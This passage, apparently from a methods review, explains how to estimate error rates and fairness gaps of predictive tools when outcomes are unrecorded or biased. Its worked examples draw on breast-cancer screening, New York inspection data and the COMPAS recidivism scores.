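This gives 12 ÷ (0.5 + 2 × 0.5) = 8 per cent in A and therefore 16 per cent in B. These are the true values, and calculating them requires both sources.

| What the assessor knows besides the records' totals | Prevalence in A | Prevalence in B | Precision in A | Precision in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The condition is twice as common in B | 4–10% | 8–20% | 20–50% | 40–100% |
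| Overall prevalence is 12% | 4–20% | 4–20% | 20–100% | 20–100% |
| Both | 8% | 16% | 40% | 80% |

The ranges come from the tool's flags and assume random recording within groups, and they can also be used to check the assumptions. A ratio of 2 fits the flags only if overall prevalence is between 6 and 15 per cent, so an outside figure of 20 per cent would mean at least one of the assumptions was wrong.

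The combination also makes better use of a small survey. With 500 interviews in each group, estimated precision was 28–52 per cent in A and 64–96 per cent in B. Using all 1,000 interviews to estimate one overall figure gives it a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. If the ratio is exact, the ranges for precision then narrow to 33–47 per cent in A and 67–93 per cent in B.

An overall figure cannot correct a wrong ratio, however. If doctors record cases in proportion to risk, the records imply a ratio of about 1.5, and the same 12 per cent gives 9.6 per cent in A and 14.4 per cent in B. Rates of 8 per cent in A and 16 per cent in B fit the overall figure equally well. A second outside figure, for A alone, would determine the rate in B. For example, 12 per cent overall and 8 per cent in A leave 16 per cent for B.

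### A model of who is ill and who gets tested

In *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2023) use a known prevalence to deal with selective labels. In their setting, doctors decide whom to test for a disease, and nobody learns whether the untested patients have it.

Each patient has recorded features, such as age, and an unobserved factor that the doctor can notice but the file omits, such as how much pain the patient is in. Two scores then describe the patient:

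risk score = weighted sum of recorded features + unobserved factor

testing score = α × risk score + second weighted sum of recorded features

An S-shaped curve turns the first score into the probability of having the disease and the second into the probability of getting a test. α sets how steeply testing rises with risk. Someone assessing fairness is mainly interested in the second set of weights, which measures departures from testing by risk alone. A negative weight for a racial group means that doctors test its members less often than other people with the same risk.

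The unobserved factor is a confounder, like the relatives the judge noticed in court. Tested patients are sicker than untested patients with identical files.

Economists know a special case of this model as the Heckman model, after James Heckman, who proposed it in the 1970s to correct for samples that are not random. In that case the outcome is a number, such as a blood reading, and the unobserved factors follow a bell-shaped normal distribution. All the unknowns are identifiable in principle, but only because the model assumes these exact mathematical forms. The average outcome among tested people is then

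average outcome if tested = weighted sum of recorded features + correction for selection

The correction follows a known curve that is almost a straight line over much of its range, so it looks like another effect of the recorded features. An analyst needs a great deal of data to separate the two, and a small departure from the assumed distribution can change the answer. Balachandar and colleagues call this weak identification. The problem is worse with yes-or-no outcomes because the data cannot determine both α and the spread of the unobserved factor, so the researchers fix one of them in advance.

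### Two constraints and what they contribute

The prevalence constraint supplies the average outcome for the whole population, so subtracting the cases found among tested people gives the number among the untested. In the study of breast cancer described below, 51 per cent of the women had a test and 3 per cent of those had a diagnosis, or about 1.5 diagnosed cases per 100 women. Without outside information, the untested women might all be healthy or all be ill, so prevalence could be anywhere from 1.5 to 50.5 per cent. If prevalence is 2 per cent, the untested half has only about 0.5 cases per 100 women in the population, which puts the risk for an untested woman at about 1 per cent.

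The expertise constraint assumes that at least one feature affects testing only through risk. In the researchers' example, a doctor has no reason to test a tall woman more often than a short one unless height changes her risk of cancer. If α is 1 and greater height adds 0.2 to the testing score, it must also add 0.2 to the risk score. Testing decisions are recorded for everyone, so the constraint gives the analyst information about risk among people without test results.

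The constraint's weakness is that it relies on the doctors' judgment. If they wrongly believed that height mattered and tested accordingly, the constraint would push the model towards the same mistake. Relying on their judgment would be inappropriate for race or income, where an assessor wants to find out whether doctors test fairly, and Balachandar and colleagues leave those features unconstrained.

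They also prove that fixing one unknown cannot, on average, make the others less certain. The proof rests on a standard identity:

total variance = average variance once the fixed value is known + variance of the estimates across possible fixed values

Neither term on the right can be negative, so the first cannot exceed the total. For example, suppose the data leave prevalences of 2 and 10 per cent equally plausible. The effect of age on the risk score is about 1 if the prevalence is 2 per cent and about −3 if it is 10 per cent, with a variance of 1 in either case. The total variance is then 1 + 4 = 5, and learning the prevalence reduces it to 1.

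An outside figure can increase certainty even when it is wrong. If the true prevalence is 2 per cent but a faulty survey puts it at 10, the variance still falls from 5 to 1, and the analyst confidently concludes that risk declines with age. The theorem averages over values that are plausible under the data and the model, so it offers no protection against a survey that counted a different condition or population. The method can also treat the outside figure as approximate, by penalising estimates that differ from it instead of ruling them out, which is safer when the figure is uncertain.

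To test whether the constraints also make the estimates more accurate, Balachandar and colleagues simulated 200 datasets of 5,000 people each and fitted the model with and without each constraint. Both constraints narrowed the uncertainty and generally brought estimates closer to the truth, except that the expertise constraint did not improve the estimated spread of the unobserved factor. The benefits remained when they quadrupled the number of features. But the simulated people followed the model exactly and the constraints were true, so these tests only measure how much a correct constraint helps.

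### Breast cancer among younger women

Balachandar and colleagues then studied 54,746 women in UK Biobank, a large research database of volunteers. The women were 45 or younger at the start, and the researchers looked at who had a mammogram and who was diagnosed with breast cancer over the next ten years. They set overall prevalence at 2 per cent, based on published cancer statistics. They let genetic risk, age, race and deprivation affect testing in any way, but assumed that height, earlier biopsies and age at first period affected it only through the risk of breast cancer.

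Without the prevalence constraint, the model estimated that the risk of cancer rises with age and then falls, which contradicts medical knowledge. The cause was the British screening programme, which invites women for mammograms from the age of 50. Women in their early forties at the start of the study reached that age during it, so many of them had routine tests. Few younger women had mammograms, and those who did probably had a reason. They were therefore at much higher risk than untested women of the same age, and the model applied this higher risk to everyone in their age group. With the constraint, the model could not assign cancer to so many untested women, and the estimated risk rose with age as expected.

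Giving more weight to tested women who resemble untested ones, a common alternative, produced the same false decline because it assumes that women with the same recorded features have the same risk whether or not they were tested. Treating all untested women as healthy gave a sensible age trend but ranked women less accurately, with an AUC of 0.60 compared with 0.63 for the constrained model.

The researchers could check the predictions for untested women who came back for a later visit. Of those in the highest fifth of predicted risk, 4.1 per cent had since been diagnosed with breast cancer, compared with 1.6 per cent in the lowest fifth. The model's estimates of the unobserved factor were also reasonable. Women in the top fifth were about twice as likely as those in the bottom fifth to have a mother or sister with breast cancer, information the researchers had kept out of the model.

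The study found less about fairness. The estimates suggest that Black and Asian women had fewer tests than their risk warranted, but the data included few of these women and both intervals include zero. The clearest departure from testing by risk was that women at high genetic risk had fewer tests than their risk warranted, probably because their doctors did not have the genetic information.

Balachandar and colleagues tested how much their results depended on the 2 per cent figure by assuming that untested women had 50 per cent more or less cancer than it implies. The results hardly changed. But this was a mild test, because untested women account for so few of the cases that overall prevalence moves only between about 1.8 and 2.2 per cent. With an outside figure of 3 per cent, the estimated risk for untested women would have been 3 per cent, the same as for tested women. Cancer statistics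 also leave out undiagnosed tumours.

### What a few hundred true outcomes can settle

Instead of using a published figure, an assessor might obtain the true outcomes (which computer scientists call labels) for a small sample, for instance by paying doctors to examine people. The assessor then doesn't need to assume that cases are recorded at random, because the doctors find unrecorded cases as well as recorded ones.

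In the running example, doctors could examine 200 randomly chosen flagged people from each group. They would find about 80 cases in A and 160 in B, so estimated precision would be 40 per cent in A and 80 per cent in B, with margins of error of about 7 and 6 points. These 400 examinations would reveal the disparity that was not visible in the records, without any survey or model.

Recall takes far more examinations to measure, because it depends on the cases that the tool missed, and these are scattered among 8,500 unflagged people in each group. If doctors examined 200 unflagged people in A, they would find about five cases, so few that recall could be anywhere from about 55 to 90 per cent. Recall is therefore one of the hardest measures to compare without the assumption of random recording, which had made it the easiest.

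Ji, Smyth and Steyvers (2020), in *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?*, calculate how many labelled people are needed to compare recall between two groups. In their example, the smaller group makes up 20 per cent of the population, a fifth of each group are cases, and recall is 95 per cent in one group and 90 per cent in the other. An assessor needs at least 96,000 labelled people to have a 95 per cent chance of estimating this five-point gap to within one point. Most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller group's cases, who would number only about 3,800. On real datasets with 50 to 200 labels, many estimated gaps were two or three times too large, and a fair number had the wrong sign.

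### Getting more from each label

The assessor also has the tool's output for everyone without a label, and can use it to correct for chance error in the sample. Suppose doctors examine 400 random people from A, of whom 80 happen to be flagged instead of the expected 60. The doctors find 32 cases among the flagged people and 8 among the other 320. From the labels alone, estimated recall is 32 ÷ 40, or 80 per cent. But the assessor knows that 1,500 of the 10,000 people in A are flagged. Applying the sample's rates to the whole group gives 600 flagged cases and about 212 unflagged ones, so estimated recall is 74 per cent, much closer to the true 75.

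Scores contain more information than flags. An analyst can use the labelled people to estimate the risk at each score, then count an unlabelled person with a 30 per cent risk as 0.3 of a case. For each group,

recall = estimated cases among flagged people ÷ estimated cases among everyone

Ji and colleagues did this with a flexible S-shaped curve for each group, and their estimates were more accurate than those from labels alone. But if the curve does not fit the true relationship between score and risk, the estimates can be precise but wrong.

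Gao and Gronsbell (2026), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, show this in a simulation with 400 labelled and 20,000 unlabelled people. When the scores behaved differently across groups, the older method substantially underestimated the gap in recall, and its 95 per cent intervals contained the true gap only about 70 per cent of the time. With 1,000 labels, they contained it less than 40 per cent of the time, because the extra labels narrowed the intervals around the wrong value.

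The Infairness method makes the estimated number of cases match the labels in each group, separately for flagged and unflagged people. The risk curve may still be wrong at particular scores, but the errors cancel in the totals used to calculate recall and precision. Infairness also uses information that the tool did not use, such as a patient's age or insurance, which makes the estimates more precise if it helps predict who is a case.

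Gao and Gronsbell used it to audit software that looks for depression in the records of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. They had labels for 872 patients and none for another 28,766. Compared with using the labels alone, the method reduced the variance of the estimated racial gaps in recall and false positive rate by at least 43.5 per cent. With the method, an assessor would need about 490 labels to match the precision of 872 labels alone. The intervals were about a quarter narrower, but neither gap was statistically significant with or without the method.

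So in this audit, almost 29,000 unlabelled patients were less useful than 700 labelled ones would have been. Even the labels may not match the true outcomes. They come from reading discharge summaries, so a patient whose depression no doctor noticed would probably count as a non-case, and unequal diagnosis would remain hidden.

### Several classifiers and twenty labels

Larger gains are possible when several classifiers have scored the same people. Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, introduce a method called Semi-Supervised Model Evaluation. (Two of the researchers also worked on PURPLE, but the methods are separate.)

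If two classifiers score each patient, each patient can be plotted as a point with one score on each axis. Cases tend to form one cloud of points and non-cases another. The labelled patients show which cloud is which, and the unlabelled ones help show each cloud's shape. A computer estimates each unlabelled patient's chance of being a case from the current clouds, redraws the clouds using those chances, and repeats both steps until the clouds stop changing. It can then estimate accuracy, AUC or any other measure that compares scores with outcomes.

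The researchers tested the method on hospital records, chemical data, online comments and other texts, where they knew the true labels but hid most of them. With 20 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled examples, the average error was 5.1 times smaller than with the labels alone. Estimates of accuracy were off by 1.5 percentage points on average, compared with 3.4 for the next-best method.

However, 20 labels are a weak baseline, and the advantage shrinks with more labels. In one set of results, it fell from 5.6-fold with 20 labels to 3.0-fold with 50 and 1.6-fold with 100. An assessor who can obtain several hundred labels should expect much less than a fivefold improvement.

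Shanmugam and colleagues also estimated performance within groups of emergency patients. For groups defined by sex, their error was 5.3 times smaller than with labels alone. It was 2.6 times smaller for race and 2.4 times smaller for age. For race and age, their method was only slightly better than that of Ji and colleagues.

The method could cause serious problems in a fairness assessment because it fits one set of clouds to everybody, so people with the same scores get the same estimated risk, whatever their group. In groups A and B, a model trained on the records gives a score of 0.2 to people whose true risk is 40 per cent in A and 80 per cent in B. A method that pools the groups would estimate about 60 per cent for both, just as the pooled survey did, and 20 labels would be too few to reveal the error. Fitting separate clouds for each group would avoid this but would require more labels.

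### When the labelled people are not typical

These methods assume that the labelled people are a random sample. Often they are not, because hospitals label the patients they treat, and collecting more labels this way does not remove the bias. In *Are Your Fairness Metrics Accurate?*, De Paolis Kaluza, Tholeti and colleagues propose a correction that uses an unlabelled sample that represents the population.

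They assume that cases and non-cases each come in several types. The labelled sample may contain too many of one type and too few of another, but people of the same type have the same distribution of features in both samples. The mixture of types may also differ between groups. This is less restrictive than assuming that people with the same features always have the same risk, or that cases always have the same distribution of features.

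Suppose half of all cases are severe and half are mild, and a tool flags 90 per cent of the severe ones and 40 per cent of the mild ones, so its recall is 65 per cent. If 80 per cent of the labelled cases are severe, recall measured on those cases is 80 per cent. An assessor who knew the true mixture could correct this by giving each severe labelled case a weight of 0.625 and each mild one a weight of 2.5. De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues estimate the mixture by fitting bell-shaped distributions to the labelled and unlabelled samples together. In tests on simulated data, the correction improved estimates of gaps in recall, false positive rate and precision. One version works even if the labelled data omit people's groups, which hospitals may withhold for privacy.

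The difficult step is finding the mild cases in the unlabelled sample, because they may look much like healthy people. If they do, separating the two groups depends on the assumed bell shapes, much as the Heckman model depends on the normal distribution. If the labelled sample contains no mild cases, it provides no examples of what they look like.

De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues applied the method to software that predicts whether a genetic variant causes disease, to find out whether such tools work equally well for people of different ancestry.

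### Working back from a tool's known error rates

Labels from an earlier study can also help with a new population. If the assessor knows how often the tool flags cases and non-cases in a group, the share it flags now is enough to work out the prevalence there. Rearranging the equation that linked prevalence to the false positive rate in the running example gives

prevalence = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

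Suppose doctors validated the screening tool in group A last year and found a recall of 75 per cent and a false positive rate of 9.8 per cent. The tool flagged 15 per cent of the group, so prevalence was (15 − 9.8) ÷ (75 − 9.8), or 8 per cent. This year it flags 20 per cent. If the error rates are unchanged, the assessor can calculate, without labelling anyone new, that prevalence has risen to about 16 per cent.

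This calculation assumes that, within each group, only the proportion of cases changes, while cases still look like earlier cases and non-cases like earlier non-cases (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026, *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*). This is plausible when more people catch a disease whose symptoms stay the same. It fails if a new variant causes milder symptoms, because the tool's recall would then fall.

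Under this assumption, a tool with equal recall and equal false positive rates in both groups will keep them when prevalence changes, but its precision and the share of people it flags will change. In A, the rise in prevalence would increase precision from 40 to about 59 per cent. Asiaee and Aryan prove that, apart from special coincidences, a useful tool that flags equal shares of two groups at one pair of prevalences will not do so at another. In their simulations, the combined gap in error rates stayed near 3 percentage points at every prevalence, while the gap in flagged shares grew from almost nothing to more than 20 points.

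The formula becomes unstable when recall and the false positive rate are close together, because it divides by the difference between them. If κ is the smallest difference that the assessor can count on and m is the number of unlabelled people in the group, the sampling error is proportional to

1 ÷ (κ × √m)

With 1,000 people from A, the flagged share has a margin of error of about 2.2 percentage points. Dividing this by 0.652 gives a margin of about 3.4 points for prevalence. A poor tool with a recall of 30 per cent and a false positive rate of 20 per cent would have a κ of only 0.1. Its margin for prevalence would be about 25 points, which is too wide to be useful for a condition that affects 8 per cent of people.

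Errors in the known rates can be just as damaging, and a larger unlabelled sample does not reduce them. When the condition is rare, errors in the false positive rate matter most. An assessor who took the false positive rate in A to be 12 per cent instead of 9.8 would estimate prevalence at 4.8 per cent instead of 8.

The error rates must also be estimated from true outcomes. The records in the running example imply a false positive rate of 12.5 per cent in both groups, and the formula then gives (15 − 12.5) ÷ (75 − 12.5), or 4 per cent, which is the same as the recorded rate. Each group needs its own validation study, because applying A's correct error rates to B gives 8 per cent, half the true prevalence.

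Asiaee and Aryan found that with about 500 unlabelled people per group, uncertainty about prevalence was no longer the main problem. But they kept the features of cases the same by design, both in their simulations and in census data that they resampled to change the prevalences, so their results cannot show how often this assumption holds in practice.

### Joining inspections to 9.6 million reports

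City governments have a sample of true outcomes because they send out inspectors. A later study by Balachandar and colleagues combines New York's inspection ratings with residents' reports from 2021 to 2023. It covers 9,615,863 reports about 139 kinds of problem, but its 1,041,415 inspections cover only five: streets, parks, rodents, food businesses and consumer complaints.

The inspections are useful only if residents' reports did not prompt them, since otherwise they would be concentrated where residents complain most. The researchers therefore removed inspections that responded to reports. The rodent data did not give the reason for each visit, so the researchers kept only visits made during sweeps, in which inspectors checked many buildings in the same area in one week.

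Inspectors' ratings help separate the number of problems in a neighbourhood from residents' willingness to report them. If inspectors give the streets of two neighbourhoods the same poor rating, but one neighbourhood complains in 40 per cent of weeks and the other in 10 per cent, the difference lies in reporting. The model estimates how the chance of a report depends on the rating and on who lives in the area, and uses this to estimate conditions from reports in places that inspectors did not visit. It also uses a neural network so that each neighbourhood's estimate draws on data from adjacent ones, as in the flood model.

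The model's predictions of later inspection ratings had an average correlation of 0.53 with the real ratings. A version that used only reports had a correlation of 0.10, although it was much better at predicting future reports. A city that chose between the two by how well they predicted reports would have picked the one that was worse at predicting inspection ratings.

Most of this improvement came from the inspection ratings rather than from combining them with the reports. To see what the reports added, the researchers discarded more and more of the ratings. For rodents, the reports kept the predictions useful when few ratings were left. For the other four kinds of problem, the reports were almost unrelated to the ratings and added little. Combining a large biased source with a small accurate one therefore helps only if the large one contains some information about the truth.

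At the same inspection rating, reports were more likely in neighbourhoods that were denser, richer, better educated, older or whiter. These associations overlap because the researchers estimated each one separately, and a rich neighbourhood, for example, is often well educated too.

The data contain no inspector ratings for the other 134 kinds of problem, so the model assumes that residents' reporting of them follows the average pattern for the five rated kinds. This assumption improved predictions in simulations where reporting habits were similar across problems. It may not hold for heating complaints, since the New York study found that unreported failures were more common where rents were higher. If tenants in richer areas are quick to report a pothole but slow to report a cold radiator, a correction learned from potholes would move the heating estimates in the wrong direction.

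## What can be said about error rates if the hidden cases could be anyone?

An assessor may know how many cases the records miss without knowing who they are. In the running example, an accurate survey would reveal 400 unrecorded cases in group A and 1,200 in group B. Unless the assessor assumes that cases were recorded at random, the tool could have flagged anywhere from none to all of them. Precision could then be anywhere from 20 to 47 per cent in A and from 20 to 100 per cent in B, so the assessor still could not tell which group has the higher precision.

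Statisticians call the ends of such a range bounds. The bounds depend only on the data and the assessor's assumptions. Here they are too wide to compare the groups, but a measured gap is sometimes large enough to remain whichever values within the bounds are the true ones.

### Rearrest and reoffending in the COMPAS data

Fogliato and colleagues derived bounds of this kind for criminal risk scores in 2020. They borrowed the idea from studies of cause and effect, in which researchers ask how strong an unseen influence would have to be to overturn a result. Their main example was COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10.

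ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the COMPAS scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with records of who had a new arrest within two years. It counted any score above 4 as a flag. Among people with no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged 45 per cent of black defendants and 23 per cent of white ones. Among people with a new arrest, it had failed to flag 28 per cent of black defendants and 48 per cent of white ones. The share of people with a new arrest who were not flagged is the false negative rate, which is 100 per cent minus recall.

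Defenders of COMPAS replied that its precision was similar for both races. When rearrest rates differ between groups, a tool cannot in general equalise precision and both error rates at once, so some people saw the error gaps as a by-product of the different rearrest rates. Fogliato and colleagues asked whether the gaps would disappear if white and black defendants reoffended equally often but police caught white reoffenders less often.

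ProPublica's counts for white defendants are:

| | Low score | Medium or high score |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest | 1,139 | 349 |
| New arrest | 461 | 505 |

Of 2,454 white defendants, 966 (39.4 per cent) had a new arrest, compared with 51.4 per cent of black defendants. If white defendants also reoffended at a rate of 51.4 per cent, another 296 of them must have reoffended without being arrested. The share of a group who are hidden reoffenders is α, which here is 296 ÷ 2,454, or 0.12.

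The rearrest rates are too high. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the file contained over 40 per cent more reoffenders than it should have, because ProPublica had applied a cut-off date only to people who did not reoffend. If the excess was 40 per cent for both races and at every score, the correct rearrest rates are about 32 and 43 per cent. The α that equalises them is then 0.11, and the two error rates do not change.

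### From the table to the bounds

A hidden reoffender belongs in the bottom row of the table instead of the top row, but stays in the same column. Write the four cells as shares of the group: p₀₀ and p₀₁ for people with no new arrest who have low and high scores, and p₁₀ and p₁₁ for people with a new arrest. Let α₀ be the share of the group who are hidden reoffenders with low scores and α₁ the share who are hidden reoffenders with high scores, so that α = α₀ + α₁. The true measures are then

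false positive rate = (p₀₁ − α₁) ÷ (p₀₀ + p₀₁ − α)

false negative rate = (p₁₀ + α₀) ÷ (p₁₀ + p₁₁ + α)

precision = (p₁₁ + α₁) ÷ (p₀₁ + p₁₁)

For a given α, none of the denominators depends on how the hidden cases split between the columns. Each measure therefore reaches its limits when all the hidden cases have low scores or all have high scores:

(p₀₁ − α) ÷ (p₀₀ + p₀₁ − α) ≤ false positive rate ≤ p₀₁ ÷ (p₀₀ + p₀₁ − α)

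p₁₀ ÷ (p₁₀ + p₁₁ + α) ≤ false negative rate ≤ (p₁₀ + α) ÷ (p₁₀ + p₁₁ + α)

p₁₁ ÷ (p₀₁ + p₁₁) ≤ precision ≤ (p₁₁ + α) ÷ (p₀₁ + p₁₁)

The formulas hold as long as each cell in the top row is large enough to contain all the hidden cases. For white defendants, the smaller cell has 349 people, so α can be at most 0.14.

With 296 hidden reoffenders, the lowest possible false positive rate is (349 − 296) ÷ (1,488 − 296), or 4.4 per cent. The other limits follow in the same way:

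| Measure | White defendants, by rearrest | White defendants, by reoffending | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 23.5% | 4.4–29.3% | 44.8% |
| False negative rate | 47.7% | 36.5–60.0% | 28.0% |
| Precision | 59.1% | 59.1–93.8% | 63.0% |

The figures for black defendants are single numbers because Fogliato and colleagues assumed, to simplify the exposition, that police had caught every black reoffender.

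The error gaps would remain even if black and white defendants reoffended at equal rates. Whoever the 296 people are, COMPAS wrongly flags black defendants more often and misses white reoffenders more often.

### Why most splits widen the gaps

COMPAS flagged 23.5 per cent of white defendants who were not rearrested and 52.3 per cent of those who were. Moving the hidden white reoffenders from the first group to the second lowers the white false positive rate if COMPAS flagged more than 23.5 per cent of them, and raises the white false negative rate if it flagged fewer than 52.3 per cent. Either change widens the gap with black defendants in that rate.

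Both gaps are therefore larger than they look whenever hidden reoffenders have high scores more often than people with no new arrest but less often than people with one. In the COMPAS data, this happens when between 70 and 154 of the 296 hidden reoffenders have high scores. Outside this range, one gap grows and the other shrinks. Fogliato and colleagues prove that the gaps cannot both shrink if the tool is better than guessing. They also think it unlikely that hidden reoffenders have high scores more often than those the police catch.

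Precision behaves differently because the measured gap is under four points. If only 33 of the hidden reoffenders have high scores, precision becomes higher for white defendants, which reverses the measured order. (The paper suggests that some split would equalise each of the three measures, but with ProPublica's counts this is possible only for precision.)

Larger values of α could reverse the gap in false positive rates, but that would take 710 hidden white reoffenders, all with low scores, which would mean that 68 per cent of white defendants reoffended. No number of hidden white reoffenders could close the gap in false negative rates. There were 349 white defendants with a high score and no new arrest, and even if all of them reoffended, COMPAS would still have missed 35 per cent of white reoffenders, compared with 28 per cent of black ones.

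### Ranking accuracy and calibration

The AUC depends on the hidden reoffenders' exact scores as well as on which side of the cut-off they fall. If an analyst ranks everyone from the lowest score to the highest,

AUC = (sum of the cases' ranks − n₁(n₁ + 1) ÷ 2) ÷ (n₁ × n₀)

where n₁ is the number of cases and n₀ the number of non-cases. The lower bound comes from treating the lowest-scoring people with no new arrest as the hidden cases, and the upper bound from treating the highest-scoring ones that way. For COMPAS the measured AUC was about 0.69 for both races. With α at 0.05, the true value for white defendants could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.76, and with α at 0.12, anywhere from 0.51 to 0.84. The second range runs from hardly better than guessing to very good, so the finding that COMPAS ranks both races equally well does not carry over from rearrest to reoffending.

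Calibration by race, which requires white and black people with the same score to reoffend equally often, is also fragile. A common test fits a logistic regression that predicts the outcome from score and race, and the tool fails if race makes a statistically significant difference. COMPAS passes this test when the outcome is rearrest, but it fails for some splits of the hidden cases if α is 0.04 and for all of them if α is 0.07. So if reoffending were really equal, COMPAS would underestimate white defendants' risk whoever the hidden reoffenders were.

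A second test, the chi-squared test, compares the races at each score separately. COMPAS would fail it if there were 20 hidden white reoffenders, all with a score of 8. When Fogliato and colleagues allowed at most a tenth of the white reoffenders at any score to be hidden, 30 hidden reoffenders were enough. But a small miscalibration can be enough to fail a significance test, and 20 people are under 1 per cent of the white defendants.

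*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), a law article, asserts that COMPAS is unbiased as a measure of rearrest but biased as a measure of reoffending. Even a small difference in the chance of arrest would make this true. Whether that difference exists depends on policing and cannot be determined from the COMPAS data.

### The Pennsylvania sentencing data

In the second example, the question was whether hidden cases could explain a bias that the records seemed to show. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission had reported that its risk tool appeared to overestimate the risk of white offenders. Fogliato and colleagues did not have that tool, so they built one from the commission's data on everyone sentenced between 2004 and 2006, and tested it on 55,031 offenders held out of the training data. Their tool had the same fault, in that white offenders had fewer new arrests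 than black offenders with the same score.

In the regression test, an α of 0.03 was enough to make calibration possible, and it remained possible for some splits until α reached about 0.13. Above that, the tool might underestimate white offenders' risk.

The chi-squared test gave a similar result. The apparent bias would vanish if 1,001 of the 31,607 white offenders had reoffended without being arrested, provided that most of the 1,001 had scores of 6 or more and no black reoffenders had escaped arrest. Police had rearrested 13,552 white offenders, so the hidden cases would be 6.9 per cent of all white reoffenders. An official who lowered white offenders' scores to fit the arrest data would widen the racial gap in scores, and the error being corrected might not exist.

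The smallest α that could overturn each finding varies enormously. The first three rows follow from ProPublica's counts.

| Finding, judged by rearrest | Smallest α that could overturn it |
|---|---|
| COMPAS wrongly flags black defendants more often | 0.29 |
| COMPAS misses white reoffenders more often | No value is enough |
| COMPAS is more precise for black defendants | 0.013 |
| COMPAS is calibrated by race (regression test) | 0.04 |
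| COMPAS is calibrated by race (chi-squared test) | 0.008 |
| The Pennsylvania tool overestimates white offenders' risk | 0.03 |

### How much random recording narrows the bounds

Under random recording, 52.3 per cent of the hidden white reoffenders (about 155 of the 296) have high scores, the same share as among those with a new arrest. Each range then narrows to a single value. For white defendants, the false positive rate is 16.3 per cent, the false negative rate stays at 47.7 per cent, precision is 77.3 per cent and the AUC is about 0.74.

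An assessor who does not know α but believes it is at most 0.12 still gets a useful result. The false negative rate does not depend on α, the false positive rate lies between 16.3 and 23.5 per cent, and precision lies between 59.1 and 77.3 per cent. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) confirmed this pattern in *The Fragility of Fairness*, using software that searches for bounds automatically. They warn that an unrealistic assumption of this kind gives "a false sense of security", and recommend first running the analysis without it to see how much of the result depends on it.

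Even if recording is random, α still has to be estimated. Fogliato and colleagues tried two common extra assumptions on the COMPAS data to estimate what share of reoffenders police had missed. When they assumed an anchor set, the estimate was 12 to 18 per cent for white defendants and 7 to 12 per cent for black defendants, depending on the model. When they assumed that features fully determine who reoffends, the estimates were about 55 and 43 per cent. Neither assumption is believable for human behaviour, and the two sets of estimates differ by a factor of three or more.

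### Hidden cases in both groups, and false arrests

The assumption that police catch every black reoffender is plainly false. Fogliato, Kuchibhotla and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records*, combined police data with the national victim survey and estimated that police learn of about half of violent offences and make an arrest for about one in five. (The share of reoffenders with a new arrest is higher than this, because someone who offends repeatedly can be caught more than once. With a one-in-five chance each time, five offences would lead to at least one arrest 67 per cent of the time.)

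One can read α more loosely, as the extra hidden reoffending among white defendants. The bounds do not depend on this reading, because they apply to each group separately. But allowing hidden cases in both groups makes the comparison less certain. Suppose 60 per cent of defendants of each race in Broward County reoffended, which implies 506 hidden white reoffenders and 317 hidden black ones. The false positive rate is then between 0 and 35.5 per cent for white defendants and between 33.0 and 54.5 per cent for black defendants. These ranges overlap, but the white rate reaches the black rate only if nearly all the hidden white reoffenders have low scores and nearly all the hidden black ones have high scores. The false negative rate is between 42 and 66 per cent for white defendants and between 24 and 38 per cent for black defendants, so those ranges still do not overlap.

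The extra hidden cases might even be among black defendants. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, examined violent crimes known to police in 16 states and found that arrests for assault and robbery were generally more likely when the offender was white. Lower arrest rates in places with a larger share of black offenders explained most of this difference. In the 2023 study, the racial differences were mostly small once the researchers allowed for unreported crimes and the characteristics of each crime. An α of 0.12 for white defendants is therefore easier to defend for drug offences than for violent ones, and COMPAS's general score covers both.

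The other simplification is to assume that there were no false arrests. If 25 of the 505 white defendants with a high score and a new arrest had not reoffended, precision measured by reoffending could be as low as 56 per cent, below the supposed minimum of 59. Mistakes in the data have the same effect. ProPublica matched scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, and found errors in 3.75 per cent of a sample of 400 cases.

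Fawkes and colleagues reversed the assumption, supposing that police catch every reoffender and that all the errors are arrests of people who did not reoffend. The bounds changed shape completely. With random errors, the data now determined the false positive rate rather than the false negative rate. They consider this version less realistic for COMPAS but note that it could suit other records.

### Are such bounds too wide to use?

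Fogliato and colleagues concede that their bounds are fairly wide. *Model Evaluation in the Dark* (2025) calculated the best and worst values that precision, recall and other measures could take when some labels are missing, and found the ranges "clearly too loose to be of use to a practitioner". It gives each missing label a probability instead.

Extreme splits are also unlikely. Fogliato and colleagues constructed one case in which every hidden reoffender has a high score. In it, everyone with a certain feature reoffends but police catch only 60 per cent of them, while police catch every reoffender without the feature. They call this example highly contrived. In simulations where the chance of arrest rose or fell smoothly with risk, the hidden reoffenders always included some people with high scores and some with low scores.

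But a wide range can still settle a question. At an α of 0.12, the possible values of the white false positive rate span 25 percentage points, and all of them are below the black rate. When the range includes both verdicts, narrowing it requires an assumption that the assessor should be able to defend. The bounds become useless mainly when nothing limits the number of hidden cases. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of prediction for rare diseases, had this problem with an unknown rate of contaminated data and reported the contamination rate at which each of its conclusions would fail.

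Bounds can also be narrow. Obradović (2022), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, applied the same reasoning to a rapid Covid-19 test. The manufacturer's study compared it with a laboratory test and reported that it missed 15.4 per cent of infections. If the laboratory test detects only 90 per cent of infections and never gives a false positive, the rapid test really missed between 20 and 23.9 per cent. The range is small because few people had a positive rapid test and a negative laboratory test, so the rapid test must also have missed most of the infections that the laboratory test missed. In data from another study, some of Obradović's bounds were less than one percentage point wide.

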